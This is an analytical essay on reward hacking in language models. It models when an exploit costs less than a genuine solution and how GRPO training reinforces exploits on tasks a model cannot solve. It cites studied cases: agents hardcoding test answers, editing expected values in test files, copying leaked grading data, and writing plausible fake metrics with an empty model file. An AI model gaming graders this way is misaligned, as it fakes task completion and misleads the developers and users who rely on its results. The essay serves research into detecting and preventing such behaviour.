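# Why AI models cheat on hard tasks: the cost of an exploit against the cost of a real solution

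## Reward hacking and the question of where it happens

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model gets a high score without doing the task, in a way the grader's designer did not intend. A model told to fix a program might, for example, rewrite the test that would have exposed the fault. Developers of large language models encounter reward hacking in training, where it teaches the model the wrong thing, and in testing, where it makes the model look more capable than it is. Researchers have recorded it many times, but they disagree about which tasks and models it occurs in, and about whether it will fade as models get better at the work itself.

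### Training on tasks that a program can grade

Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI labs and at the companies that sell them training tasks, describe how reinforcement learning works for language models. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and makes an attempt. A grader, usually automatic, scores the attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. In a typical task, the model is given a code repository with a bug and some failing tests, and the grader runs the tests to check that they now pass. For a spreadsheet task, the grader might compare the model's pivot table with a reference solution.

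Some common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and shift the model towards the ones that passed. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Because the algorithm uses only the score, an attempt that passes without fixing a bug is reinforced as much as one that fixes it.

That would be harmless if the score tracked exactly what the designer wanted. But a score has to be measurable, and *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) points out that this always leaves it simpler than the designer's intention. For example, passing tests stand in for working code, and user ratings stand in for a helpful conversation (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026).

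A grader can also reject good work. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, cites two audits that found this kind of problem. Epoch AI, a research group, found errors in about a third of the official solutions to its own FrontierMath problems, which expert mathematicians had reviewed. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the tasks it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of bug fixing, tested for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. When the answer key is wrong, correct reasoning earns no credit, and a model can get a high score only by gaming the grader.

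### A test that passes without a fix

Suppose a function should return the number of days in February for a given year but always returns 28, and a model is asked to fix it so that the tests pass. One test checks that 2023 gives 28 and another that 2024 gives 29. The task's designer wants the model to implement the leap-year rule, but the model can instead add a line that returns 29 for 2024 and 28 for every other year. Both tests then pass, but the function is still wrong for 2028. The model can also change the expected answer for 2024 in the test file from 29 to 28, so that both tests pass while the function still returns 28 for every year.

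*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark built around these two moves. The coding agent works in a folder that holds the problem, a template for the solution, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit all four. Models can also cheat by using leaked answers. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a training run at the AI developer Poolside whose score on a coding benchmark rose 20% over a weekend, to a level that would have topped the leaderboard. The task files still contained the repository's later history, which included the answers.

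Models can reward hack even when they understand the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the independent evaluator METR describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code but, when asked, disavowed cheating and showed that they knew what users wanted. Whether a model understood the task makes no difference to the validity of the test. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood.

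### Terms and measures

An exploit is a way of getting the score without doing the task, such as hardcoding the year 2024 or reading a leaked answer. A genuine solution does the task as intended. The genuine solve rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed when no exploit is available.

This last quantity is hard to measure because most test environments contain exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) uses a close substitute, the hack-free win rate, which is the probability that a model wins a game given that it did not hack in that game. This can overstate the genuine solve rate. Suppose a model plays 100 games and can win 50 of them without hacking. If it hacks in 40 of the other 50, 60 hack-free games remain, and it wins 50 of those. Its hack-free win rate is 83%, while its genuine solve rate is 50%.

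The hack rate is the share of attempts in which the model uses an exploit. Studies draw the boundaries of it differently:

- Gabor and colleagues set apart "heuristic solutions", code that handles many of the test cases by a partial method and fails in general. Anthropic's Claude Code agent hardcoded test cases on about 2% of their well-posed problems. If heuristic solutions counted as hacks, its rate would be about 23%.
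- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, scores correctness and exploitation separately, so that one run can be both correct and a hack.
- Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the leaked answers beforehand and counted the searches for them, which had no chance of success.

Rates from different studies are therefore seldom comparable as they stand.

Propensity is how readily a model uses an exploit it could use, at given costs. A low hack rate does not establish a low propensity, because the model may have missed the exploit. The research group EleutherAI reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that it trained several models on examples of exploits, and that the smallest, Qwen 3 4B, still failed to find many types of hack. Models of similar ability can also have different hack rates. Roth and colleagues found that two OpenAI models, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5-codex, had almost the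 same hack-free win rate, about 52%, but gpt-5.4 hacked in 8.5% of its runs and gpt-5-codex in 23.3%.

The edge of ability is the difficulty at which a model's genuine solutions no longer fit within its limit on steps, tokens or time, so its genuine solve rate falls steeply. One way to find tasks near this edge is to let the model try each task many times and measure how much its score varies. This method led Gui to study cheating. With a pass-or-fail score and a genuine solve rate of *g*, the variance is *g*(1 − *g*), which is zero if the model always passes or always fails and largest if it passes half the time.

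Whether a problem is hard, meaning near the edge of what a model can solve, depends on the model. On the same 145 well-posed problems, Gabor and colleagues found legitimate and correct solutions from OpenAI's Codex agent on 77%, from Google's Gemini CLI on 59% and from Claude Code on 42%. Codex therefore properly solved at least 51 problems that Claude Code did not. If a model never genuinely solves a task, the task may be beyond that model or it may be broken.

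### Three forecasts

One forecast is that better models will hack more, because finding an exploit is itself a skill. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early evidence for this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' capabilities, such as model size and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, sometimes with a sudden shift at a threshold. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* applies the idea to language models. Many of the exploits it lists would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, so difficult exploits should become more frequent once models can carry them out. The post leaves open what further gains in capability would do after that.

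The opposite forecast is that hacking will fall, because a model that can do the task doesn't need an exploit. Recent reports are consistent with this. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relayed a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Barber and Denain also write that models have become better at not hacking over the past year, although their interviewees still ranked resistance to hacking first among the qualities of a good training task. A drop like this has at least two possible causes. Models may no longer need exploits, as the forecast claims, or developers may have trained them not to use exploits.

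The remaining forecast is that models will hack mainly on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that these tasks will get harder as models improve. A model will tend to take an exploit when it is easier than the genuine solution, and genuine solutions become hard near that limit. Gui saw a pattern of this sort in repair tasks from large open-source projects. Models usually made an honest attempt first and searched for the published fix once they got stuck. Such searches were rare on easy problems, and more models tended to search on harder ones. If this pattern holds generally, a better model will stop hacking on the tasks that used to defeat its predecessor and start hacking on tasks its predecessor was never given.

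Studies disagree on whether stronger models hack more than weaker ones. Rogero lists some that found more hacking in the more capable models, with exceptions for particular model families, and one that found less. Part of the disagreement may be real, but part arises because "the hack rate" can mean different things.

### Three hack rates

News reports usually give the hack rate on a fixed set of tasks. The AI safety firm Gray Swan, for example, runs every model through the same 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Although both models face the same tasks, those tasks may be closer to the limit of one model's abilities than the other's.

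A developer has more reason to care about the hack rate on the tasks it currently trains and tests on, which get harder as the model improves. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want tasks that the model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. When the pass rate reaches around 70%, a lab might discard the task and move on to harder ones.

Then there is the hack rate at a given genuine solve rate, which compares models on tasks that are equally hard *for them*. The other two rates are averages of this one. Let *s*(*g*) be the share of tasks in a set on which a model has genuine solve rate *g*, and *h*(*g*) its hack rate on those tasks:

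hack rate on the set = Σ *s*(*g*) × *h*(*g*), summed over all values of *g*

As an invented example, suppose every task is either easy for a model, meaning the model nearly always solves it, or hard, meaning it rarely does. The old set is 60% hard tasks for the older model but only 10% for the newer one, so the developer writes a new set that is 60% hard tasks for the newer model. Every model hacks on 1% of its attempts at tasks that are easy for it.

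| Model | Hack rate on tasks it rarely solves | Hack rate on the old set | Hack rate on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 18.4% | not run |
| Newer model, same habits | 30% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| Newer model, finds more exploits | 45% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Newer model, holds back from exploits | 5% | 1.4% | 3.4% |

The hack rate on the old set falls in every version of the newer model, including the one that hacks more readily when stuck. The forecast that hacking falls because models no longer need exploits is about the old set, and it can be true while hacking on new work stays level or gets worse. Gabor and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. Hacking by Anthropic's reasoning models declined over time on a fixed benchmark, but they write that it may have been "pushed to harder tasks over time."

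Under the moving-edge forecast, *h*(*g*) stays roughly the same on the new set, so the hacking rate on current tasks should not fall much as long as developers keep replacing the tasks. Under the forecast that hacking rises with capability, *h*(*g*) itself is higher for stronger models, so if two models have the same chance of solving their tasks properly, the stronger one will hack more.

Direct evidence on that last claim is scarce and mixed. Impossible tasks allow one clean comparison, because every model's genuine solve rate on them is zero. NIST cites an experiment with impossible versions of common benchmarks in which more capable models generally cheated more. On science and mathematics questions, by contrast, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) finds that weaker models hack more often when they fail to solve a problem legitimately, with a correlation of −0.86 between a model's accuracy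 and how often it hacks when stuck. Strong and weak models get stuck on different problems, however, so this only approximates a comparison at equal solve rates.

For a fair comparison, tasks must match in their available exploits as well as their difficulty. In the same study, the hack rate ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, to 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, even though PHYBench was among the hardest sets. The study tentatively attributes this to whole numbers being easier to guess and check than formulas.

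## When an exploit is cheaper than a real solution

In one task in Thaman's benchmark, a model has to find the IDs of all requests in a 50 MB service log that match a time window and certain error codes. Solving it takes about eight tool calls to parse and filter the log, remove duplicates and write out the IDs. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder and found a file of grading data that the instructions did not mention. The file contained the finished list, and o3 copied it into its answer in two tool calls. After Thaman removed the grading data, o3 solved the task properly.

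Thaman argues that a model hacks when an exploit is simpler than the honest solution, given how the model searches. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a hack-detection method built on the same premise. Measuring the effort of both routes in the same units makes the premise easier to test.

### What each route costs

A model may need several attempts at a route that sometimes fails. If the attempts are independent, the expected number for one success is 1 divided by the chance of success, so:

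solution cost = effort per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

If o3 solved the log task on every attempt, it would need eight tool calls per solution. If it succeeded half the time, it would need an average of 16, and if it succeeded one time in ten, 80. Harder tasks tend to raise this number because attempts get longer and fewer succeed.

An exploit has a cost of the same form, with some additions:

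exploit cost = search + (effort per attempt ÷ chance that it works) + expected penalty + aversion

Search is the effort of finding the exploit. On the log task this took one directory listing, but other exploits are harder to find. Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answers in a hidden file. The models that hacked often played several games before they discovered the file, and after one hack they almost always hacked again. The effort of searching would produce this pattern, since a model that knows where the file is only has to open it. But models also tend to repeat what is already in their context, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

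An exploit can take less work per success than a real solution, even if it is no quicker, because it is more reliable. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The models learned to write out ordinary reasoning and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer. The minus sign saves no work on the attempt, but every such attempt passes.

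The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss, and in benchmarks it is often close to zero. For example, Thaman's system prompt does not mention monitoring, and a run that copies the leaked IDs still counts as correct.

Aversion is a model's reluctance to use exploits, measured as the extra effort it will make to avoid one. A model that would make as many as six extra calls rather than copy the IDs has an aversion of six. For that model, the two options in the log task are tied, because the exploit's two calls plus the aversion of six equal the eight calls the real solution takes.

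If the argument is right, a model will use whichever requires less work, the exploit or the real solution, provided it fits within the model's limit on steps, tokens or time. If neither fits, the model will fail.

### How difficulty changes the comparison

Making a task harder may add little to the effort an exploit takes. One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a game in Roth and colleagues' benchmark. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Roth and colleagues planted a bug that lets the player break the size rule. The player can then move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, and bring the others back, which takes only 2*n* − 1 moves. The bug saves two of seven moves with three disks and 1,004 of 1,023 with ten.

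A simple model makes it possible to work out where hacking should start and stop. Its numbers are invented and describe no real system. Let *d* be the difficulty of a task and *C* the capability of an AI model, measured on the same scale:

solution cost = exp(*d* − *C*)

exploit cost = *E* × exp(*g*·*d* − *b*·*C*)

Raising difficulty by 1 multiplies the solution cost by about 2.7, and raising capability by 1 divides it by the same number. *g* sets how strongly difficulty raises the exploit cost, and *b* sets how strongly capability lowers it. *E* is the exploit cost when difficulty and capability are both zero. As in the Tower of Hanoi, the exploit cost grows more slowly with difficulty than the solution cost does, so *g* lies between 0 and 1. The exploit cost includes search, but penalties and aversion are set to zero for now.

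The budget is 1. The real solution fits within it as long as *d* is at most *C*, so the edge of ability is at *d* = *C*.

The crossing point is the difficulty at which the two costs are equal. Taking logarithms, the exploit is cheaper when

ln *E* + *g*·*d* − *b*·*C* < *d* − *C*

which rearranges to

*d* > (ln *E* + (1 − *b*)·*C*) / (1 − *g*)

The exploit must also fit within the budget, so the logarithm of its cost can be at most zero. This gives the highest difficulty at which the exploit is affordable:

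*d* ≤ (*b*·*C* − ln *E*) / *g*

The model hacks between these two difficulties. With ln *E* = −1, *g* = 0.5 and *C* = 0, the range runs from −2 to +2:

| Difficulty | Solution cost | Exploit cost | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Solves the task |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | Either (crossing point) |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | Hacks (edge of ability) |
| +2 | 7.39 | 1.00 | Hacks, using its whole budget |
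| +3 | 20.09 | 1.65 | Fails |

On this account, a model hacks mostly on tasks near the limit of its ability, and stops on tasks that are far too hard because even the exploit is beyond it.

The upper limit depends on *g* being above zero, but some exploits take the same effort however hard the task is. Another task in Thaman's benchmark asks for a five-step machine-learning pipeline that includes training a model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script for checking submissions, which checked only for three numbers in a report and a model file, and then wrote plausible numbers and an empty file. This would have taken no more effort if the training had needed a week.

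For an exploit like this, *g* = 0 and the exploit cost is *E* × exp(−*b*·*C*) at every difficulty. If the model can carry out the exploit on one task, it can do so on every task, so it hacks at every difficulty above the crossing point. On very hard tasks, the hack rate should therefore fall again if exploits get harder along with the task, and stay high if they do not.

### When hacking moves with the edge

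Now let capability rise from 0 to 5, with ln *E* = −1 and *g* = 0.5 as before. The edge of ability moves to *d* = 5. What happens to hacking depends on *b*, the extent to which the same rise in capability makes the exploit cheaper:

| *b* | Exploit cost at the edge | Hacking starts | Hacking ends | Range relative to the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 3 | 7 | −2 to +2 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 | 10 | −5 to +5 |
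| 0.2 | 1.65 | – | – | Empty |

With *b* = 0.5, the range of difficulties at which the model hacks has moved up with the edge and kept its width. With *b* = 0.8, it is two and a half times as wide. With *b* = 0.2, the formulas put the start of the range at 6 and the end at 4, so the model never hacks. It solves the task up to difficulty 5 and can neither solve nor hack it above that.

The exploit cost at the edge explains all three results. Setting *d* = *C* gives

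exploit cost at the edge = *E* × exp((*g* − *b*)·*C*)

If this cost is below 1, the model hacks on a range of tasks that includes the edge, and if it is above 1, the model never hacks. The cost stays the same as capability grows only if *b* = *g*. One unit of capability cancels one unit of difficulty in the solution cost and *b*/*g* units in the exploit cost, so the range of tasks the model hacks stays the same distance from the edge only when these two rates are equal.

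There is no general reason for *b* and *g* to be equal. Solving a harder programming problem and finding a leaked answer require different skills, and a new generation of models may improve more at one than at the other. The moving-edge forecast therefore rests on an assumption that needs to be tested. If *b* is greater than *g*, better models will hack on a wider range of tasks, which matches the forecast that hacking rises with capability. If *b* is smaller than *g*, hacking will shrink even if developers keep replacing old tasks with harder ones. In the example with *b* = 0.2, it disappears once capability passes 3.3.

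The value of *b* also affects whether a model that becomes more capable still hacks on the tasks it used to hack on. At capability 0, the model hacked on tasks of difficulty −2 to +2. At capability 5, it solves all of these properly if *b* = 0.5, but if *b* = 0.8 it still hacks on those between 0 and +2, even though it could solve them with less than 5% of its budget.

### Exploits on tasks the model can solve

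A model that compares only costs will hack on tasks well below the edge. In the first example, hacking starts at −2, where the genuine solution would use 14% of the budget. With *C* = 5 and *b* = 0.8, hacking starts where that solution would use less than 1%. The o3 run on the log task fits this prediction, since o3 solved the task properly once the leaked IDs were gone, but one run cannot show how common this is.

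An aversion to exploits moves the start upwards. Suppose it adds a fixed amount *A*, in units of the budget, to the exploit's cost in the comparison, without using any steps or tokens. At *C* = 0, *A* = 0.05 moves the start from −2 to about −1.5, and *A* = 0.63 moves it to the edge.

A somewhat stronger aversion does not change where hacking starts any further. Beyond the edge, the genuine solution exceeds the model's budget, so the only options left are the exploit and failure. If passing is worth three times the budget to the model, hacking starts at the edge and ends at +2 for any aversion between 0.63 and 2. Above 2, the upper end of this range falls, and above 2.63 the model always fails rather than use the exploit.

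Models with quite different aversions could therefore show the same pattern of hacking near the edge. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to vary the penalty for failing. The aversion needed to keep a model from hacking below its edge may also grow with capability. At *C* = 5 and *b* = 0.8, the required aversion is 0.92, compared with 0.63 at *C* = 0.

Instructions against hacking may work like a temporary aversion to it. In Roth and colleagues' games, explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hack rate of all five models tested but did not end hacking.

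A model with no aversion to cheating might also solve easy tasks properly if the extra effort doesn't lower its score. Most graders score only the result. Thaman gives models 15 minutes per task, and as long as both routes finish in time, a route with eight calls scores the same as a route with two. The exploit then has an advantage only where the genuine solution might fail or run out of time. If this is right, hacking should also start near the edge of the model's ability, and shortening the time limit should produce hacking on tasks the model previously solved properly.

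### Forerunners in economics

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in pay. Their standard model assumes that an employer cannot see how a worker spends effort and can only pay for measured results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the worker several tasks that compete for the same attention. Pay for performance then makes the worker work harder and draws attention towards whatever the employer measures. The paper's main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

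Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work is finished on time, but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done without care is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how those hours are divided between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, would lead the contractor to put all of their attention into speed, so the best contract pays a fixed wage.

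Reinforcement learning cannot use this solution, because a model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. They also point out that an employer can encourage one activity without paying more for it, by restricting competing activities. This applies better to reinforcement learning, and Thaman did it in the log task by removing the grading data, which eliminated the alternative to honest work without changing the reward for it.

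The closest economic parallel to an exploit is in Holmström's Nobel lecture. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a worker who can raise the measured output *x* in two ways, through real work *e*₁ or through manipulation *e*₂:

*x* = *e*₁ + *e*₂

The employer values only the work, *e*₁, but pays a rate α for each unit of *x*. The worker increases each activity until one more unit would cost them more than α. Raising α therefore increases both work and manipulation, so the best rate is below the full value of the work.

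How far the best pay rate falls below the value of the work depends on how costly manipulation is to the worker. Suppose real work costs the worker *e*₁²/2 and manipulation costs *k*·*e*₂²/2. At a pay rate of α, the worker chooses *e*₁ = α and *e*₂ = α/*k*, and the rate that creates the most value after costs is *k*/(*k* + 1) of what the work is worth. That is a half if manipulation is as costly as work, and a fifth if it costs a quarter as much.

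Holmström adds that the worker may morally dislike manipulation, which corresponds to aversion in the cost model. But Holmström's worker mixes real work with manipulation, because each activity gets more costly the more of it the worker does, whereas the AI model above switches completely at the crossing point. A coding agent could behave in either way. It might mix the two, for example, by fixing three bugs properly and hardcoding the result of a fourth.

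His example of manipulation is the American bank Wells Fargo, which gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to each customer. As the bank tightened its sales targets, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. Tighter targets are like harder tasks because they made honest selling less likely to succeed without making false accounts any harder to open.

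Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out exactly when people will game an evaluation instead of improving. In their classroom example, a student can divide a fixed amount of effort among three activities. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

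Let one unit of studying contribute *s*ₜ to the test and *s*ₕ to the homework. One unit of cheating contributes *c*ₜ to the test, and one unit of copying contributes *c*ₕ to the homework. To replace a unit of studying without losing marks, the student needs *s*ₜ/*c*ₜ units of cheating and *s*ₕ/*c*ₕ units of copying. If

*s*ₜ/*c*ₜ + *s*ₕ/*c*ₕ < 1

the replacement takes less effort than the studying did, and the student can use what is left to raise the marks further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this case the student will not study at all, under any grading scheme in which higher marks never lower the grade. This holds for any amount of effort the student has and for any diminishing returns to effort.

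If the sum is 1 or more, the teacher can weight the two marks so that the student only studies. Suppose studying contributes 2 to each mark, while cheating and copying each contribute 3 to just one. Cheating and copying each raise their mark faster than studying does, but the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. If marks rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds makes studying the best choice, because studying raises both marks.

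Their example doesn't include difficulty, but it is easy to add. Suppose the material gets harder, so that a unit of studying now contributes 1 to each mark instead of 2, while gaming still contributes 3. The sum drops from 4/3 to 2/3, passing a crossing point below which no weighting will get the student to study.

The example also suggests a way to protect a grader. If the teacher graded only the test, the sum in the easier case would be 2/3 and the student would cheat. The homework helps because the student has to game it separately. For an AI model, a second check would make cheating harder in the same way, as long as one genuine solution passes both checks but a single exploit, such as a leaked file, does not.

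Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the agent finds the best use of its effort and that the evaluator knows how effort turns into marks. A developer who has not found the exploit lacks this knowledge, and so cannot calculate whether the condition holds.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to AI agents. Their agent divides limited effort among many qualities of its output, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated qualities. The proof assumes that the evaluation has some influence on the agent beyond the designer's real aims, and most of the result follows from that assumption. The result also concerns neglect of unmeasured quality, which is a broader problem than the use of exploits.

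Wang and Huang conjecture that a weak agent does best to spend all its effort on the task. They suggest that a strong agent gains less and less from additional work on the task, and that beyond some threshold it does better to spend part of its effort making the evaluation less accurate. They do not have a complete proof.

In this conjecture an agent hacks because it has effort to spare, while in the cost model it hacks because a genuine solution takes a lot of effort. Which explanation applies may depend on how the task is scored. A model that can easily reach a pass mark has nothing more to gain, but when the score keeps rising with faster code or higher ratings, a strong model might hack even on tasks well within its ability.

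### Whether models compare costs

The cost model treats the AI model as if it knew both costs and chose the lower one. Wang and Huang argue that this kind of assumption only has to predict behaviour correctly. They propose a test from consumer economics, which involves varying an agent's budget and the price of each option and checking whether its choices are consistent with maximising some single objective.

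Some models' written reasoning refers to effort. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploit episodes from models whose reasoning was visible. In one typical example, the stated reason for checking an index first is that it "would be much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs." However, Thaman describes the paper's full traces as reconstructions of recurring patterns, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its choice.

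The hack rates are evidence against the idea that models cheat whenever it takes less effort. On the log-forensics tasks, o3 used exploits in 13.2% of runs. If every task had an exploit that saved as much work as making two calls instead of eight, a model that always took the easier route would have hacked nearly every time. Some of the other tasks may have had no easy exploit, and in some runs o3 may not have looked in the right folder. It may also have had an aversion to cheating that was sometimes strong enough to stop it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits on the log tasks, which is hard to explain by the effort a real solution takes, because it solved slightly fewer of the benchmark's tasks than o3.

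Wang and colleagues measured more directly how much reasoning an exploit takes. They planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks, such as the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and trained models until they exploited the loopholes. They then cut off each model's reasoning at various points, forced it to answer, and recorded how often the answer earned the reward. Models that hacked could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models trained without loopholes needed most of theirs. In one mathematics experiment, this measure identified hacks almost perfectly, but a second language model that read the reasoning scored only about 0.7 out of 1.

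These exploits did need less reasoning, as assumed in the cost model, but most of the AI models did not write less. The length of their reasoning changed in much the same way as that of models that were not hacking, whereas a model trying to save tokens would have stopped early. An exception was the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which stopped writing out its reasoning altogether in a coding task where any program containing the word "else" passed. For the other models, the benefit of the exploit was a higher chance of reward.

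A model also has to estimate in advance how much effort a real solution will take, and each failed attempt is a reason to revise the estimate. Suppose it starts with a 50% estimate that it can solve a task, and each attempt at a task it can solve succeeds half the time. Its first attempt has a 25% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that it can solve the task has dropped to 11%, and the next attempt has a chance of under 6%. If each attempt takes eight calls, the effort per expected success has risen from 32 calls to 144.

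An exploit that takes 50 calls was a bad choice at the start but is now a good one, even though the task has not changed. This could explain why the models in Gui's study usually searched for the published fix only once they were stuck. It also means that the point at which an exploit takes less effort than a real solution depends on the task, the model, and what has happened in the attempt so far.

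If exploits pass more often than genuine attempts on hard tasks, training can lead a model to use exploits on those tasks even if it never compares the two approaches.

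## How training reinforces exploits on tasks the model cannot solve

On a task that a model cannot solve, only exploits pass, so they are the only successes that training can reinforce. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is a genuine success and *e* the chance that it passes through an exploit. The pass rate is then

*s* = *p* + *e*

Effort matters here only through these chances, so the outcome of training depends on how *e* compares with *p*.

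### How much one success counts

DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each task. To get each attempt's weight, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

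If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is *s* and the standard deviation is √(*s*(1 − *s*)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the weight of each success from this:

(1 − *s*) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)) = √((1 − *s*)/*s*)

Successes therefore count for more when they are rare. For an exploit that appears in 1% of attempts, the weights are:

| Genuine successes (*p*) | Pass rate (*s*) | Weight of each success | Exploit's share of the push (*e* × weight) |
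|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 9.95 | 0.0995 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.98 | 0.0098 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.0031 |

The exploit is equally common in all three rows, but training reinforces it ten times as much on the task the model never solves as on the task it solves half the time, and over thirty times as much as on the task it nearly always solves.

These weights assume large groups. If one attempt in a group of 16 passes, the measured pass rate is 1/16 and the weight is √15, or about 3.9. A passing attempt still gets more weight on a hard task than on an easy one, but the difference is smaller.

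The model can still learn slowly from heavily weighted successes, because they are rare. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives a total push towards successes of √(*s*(1 − *s*)) per attempt, which is 0.10 in the first row and 0.50 in the second. Without the exploit, the model would learn nothing from the first task, because every attempt would fail.

### Which behaviour pulls ahead

Training gives an exploit and a genuine solution to the same task the same weight, so which one it reinforces more depends on how often each occurs.

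A simple model treats genuine success, exploit and failure as three options. Each option has a score *z*, and its probability is proportional to exp(*z*), a rule known as softmax. Basic policy-gradient training changes each score at a rate equal to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward is *s*, so:

d*z*ₚ/d*t* = *p*(1 − *s*)

d*z*ₑ/d*t* = *e*(1 − *s*)

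The ratio *e*/*p* equals exp(*z*ₑ − *z*ₚ), so its logarithm is the difference between the two scores. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

d/d*t* log(*e*/*p*) = (*e* − *p*)(1 − *s*)

As long as some attempts fail, 1 − *s* is positive, and the more likely option pulls further ahead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove a general version that covers unequal rewards in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive a matching result for GRPO in mathematics training, where one correct method crowds out the others. An exploit that fools the grader is scored as correct, so it competes with real solutions in the same way.

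Following the equations until 95% of attempts pass gives these results:

| Genuine at start | Exploit at start | Genuine at 95% pass rate | Exploit at 95% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 1% | 91% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 94.7% |

A developer who saw only the pass rate could not tell these three tasks apart. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the speed of training but not its end result.

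Some developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Mroueh's analysis of GRPO with such a penalty implies that, if each round of training reaches its optimum, the ratio of exploits to genuine solutions (*e*/*p*) stays at its original value, but exploits still make up most of the passes on the hardest task. If the model starts with a 0.1% chance of solving that task and a 1% chance of exploiting it, then when 95% of attempts pass, about 86% of attempts would be exploits and 9% genuine solutions.

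The model also assumes that all genuine solutions are one behaviour. If a solve rate of 30% is spread evenly over thirty unrelated methods, each is as likely as a 1% exploit, and none of them becomes more likely than the exploit during training.

### Why rare exploits are slow to grow

Training cannot reinforce an exploit until the model happens to use it. The chance that a 1% exploit appears at least once in a group of 16 is

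1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

If an exploit has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each attempt, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including it. Larger groups find rare exploits sooner, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that they can make widespread hacking start earlier. Small groups are also likely to miss rare genuine solutions. Lochab and colleagues show that a solution that appears much less than once per group on average gets almost no reinforcement and tends to lose probability to other solutions.

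Prime Intellect measured the effect of rarity with an artificial exploit. Its researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. They ran a separate experiment for each word:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
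| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays an exploit but does not prevent it. The softmax model with GRPO's weights gives similar results. It predicts that "copper" should take nearly six times as long as "forgotten", and the actual ratio was four. The starting shares are all close to multiples of 1 in 640, so the shares for the rarest words are probably based on one to three stories each.

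### One exploit for many tasks

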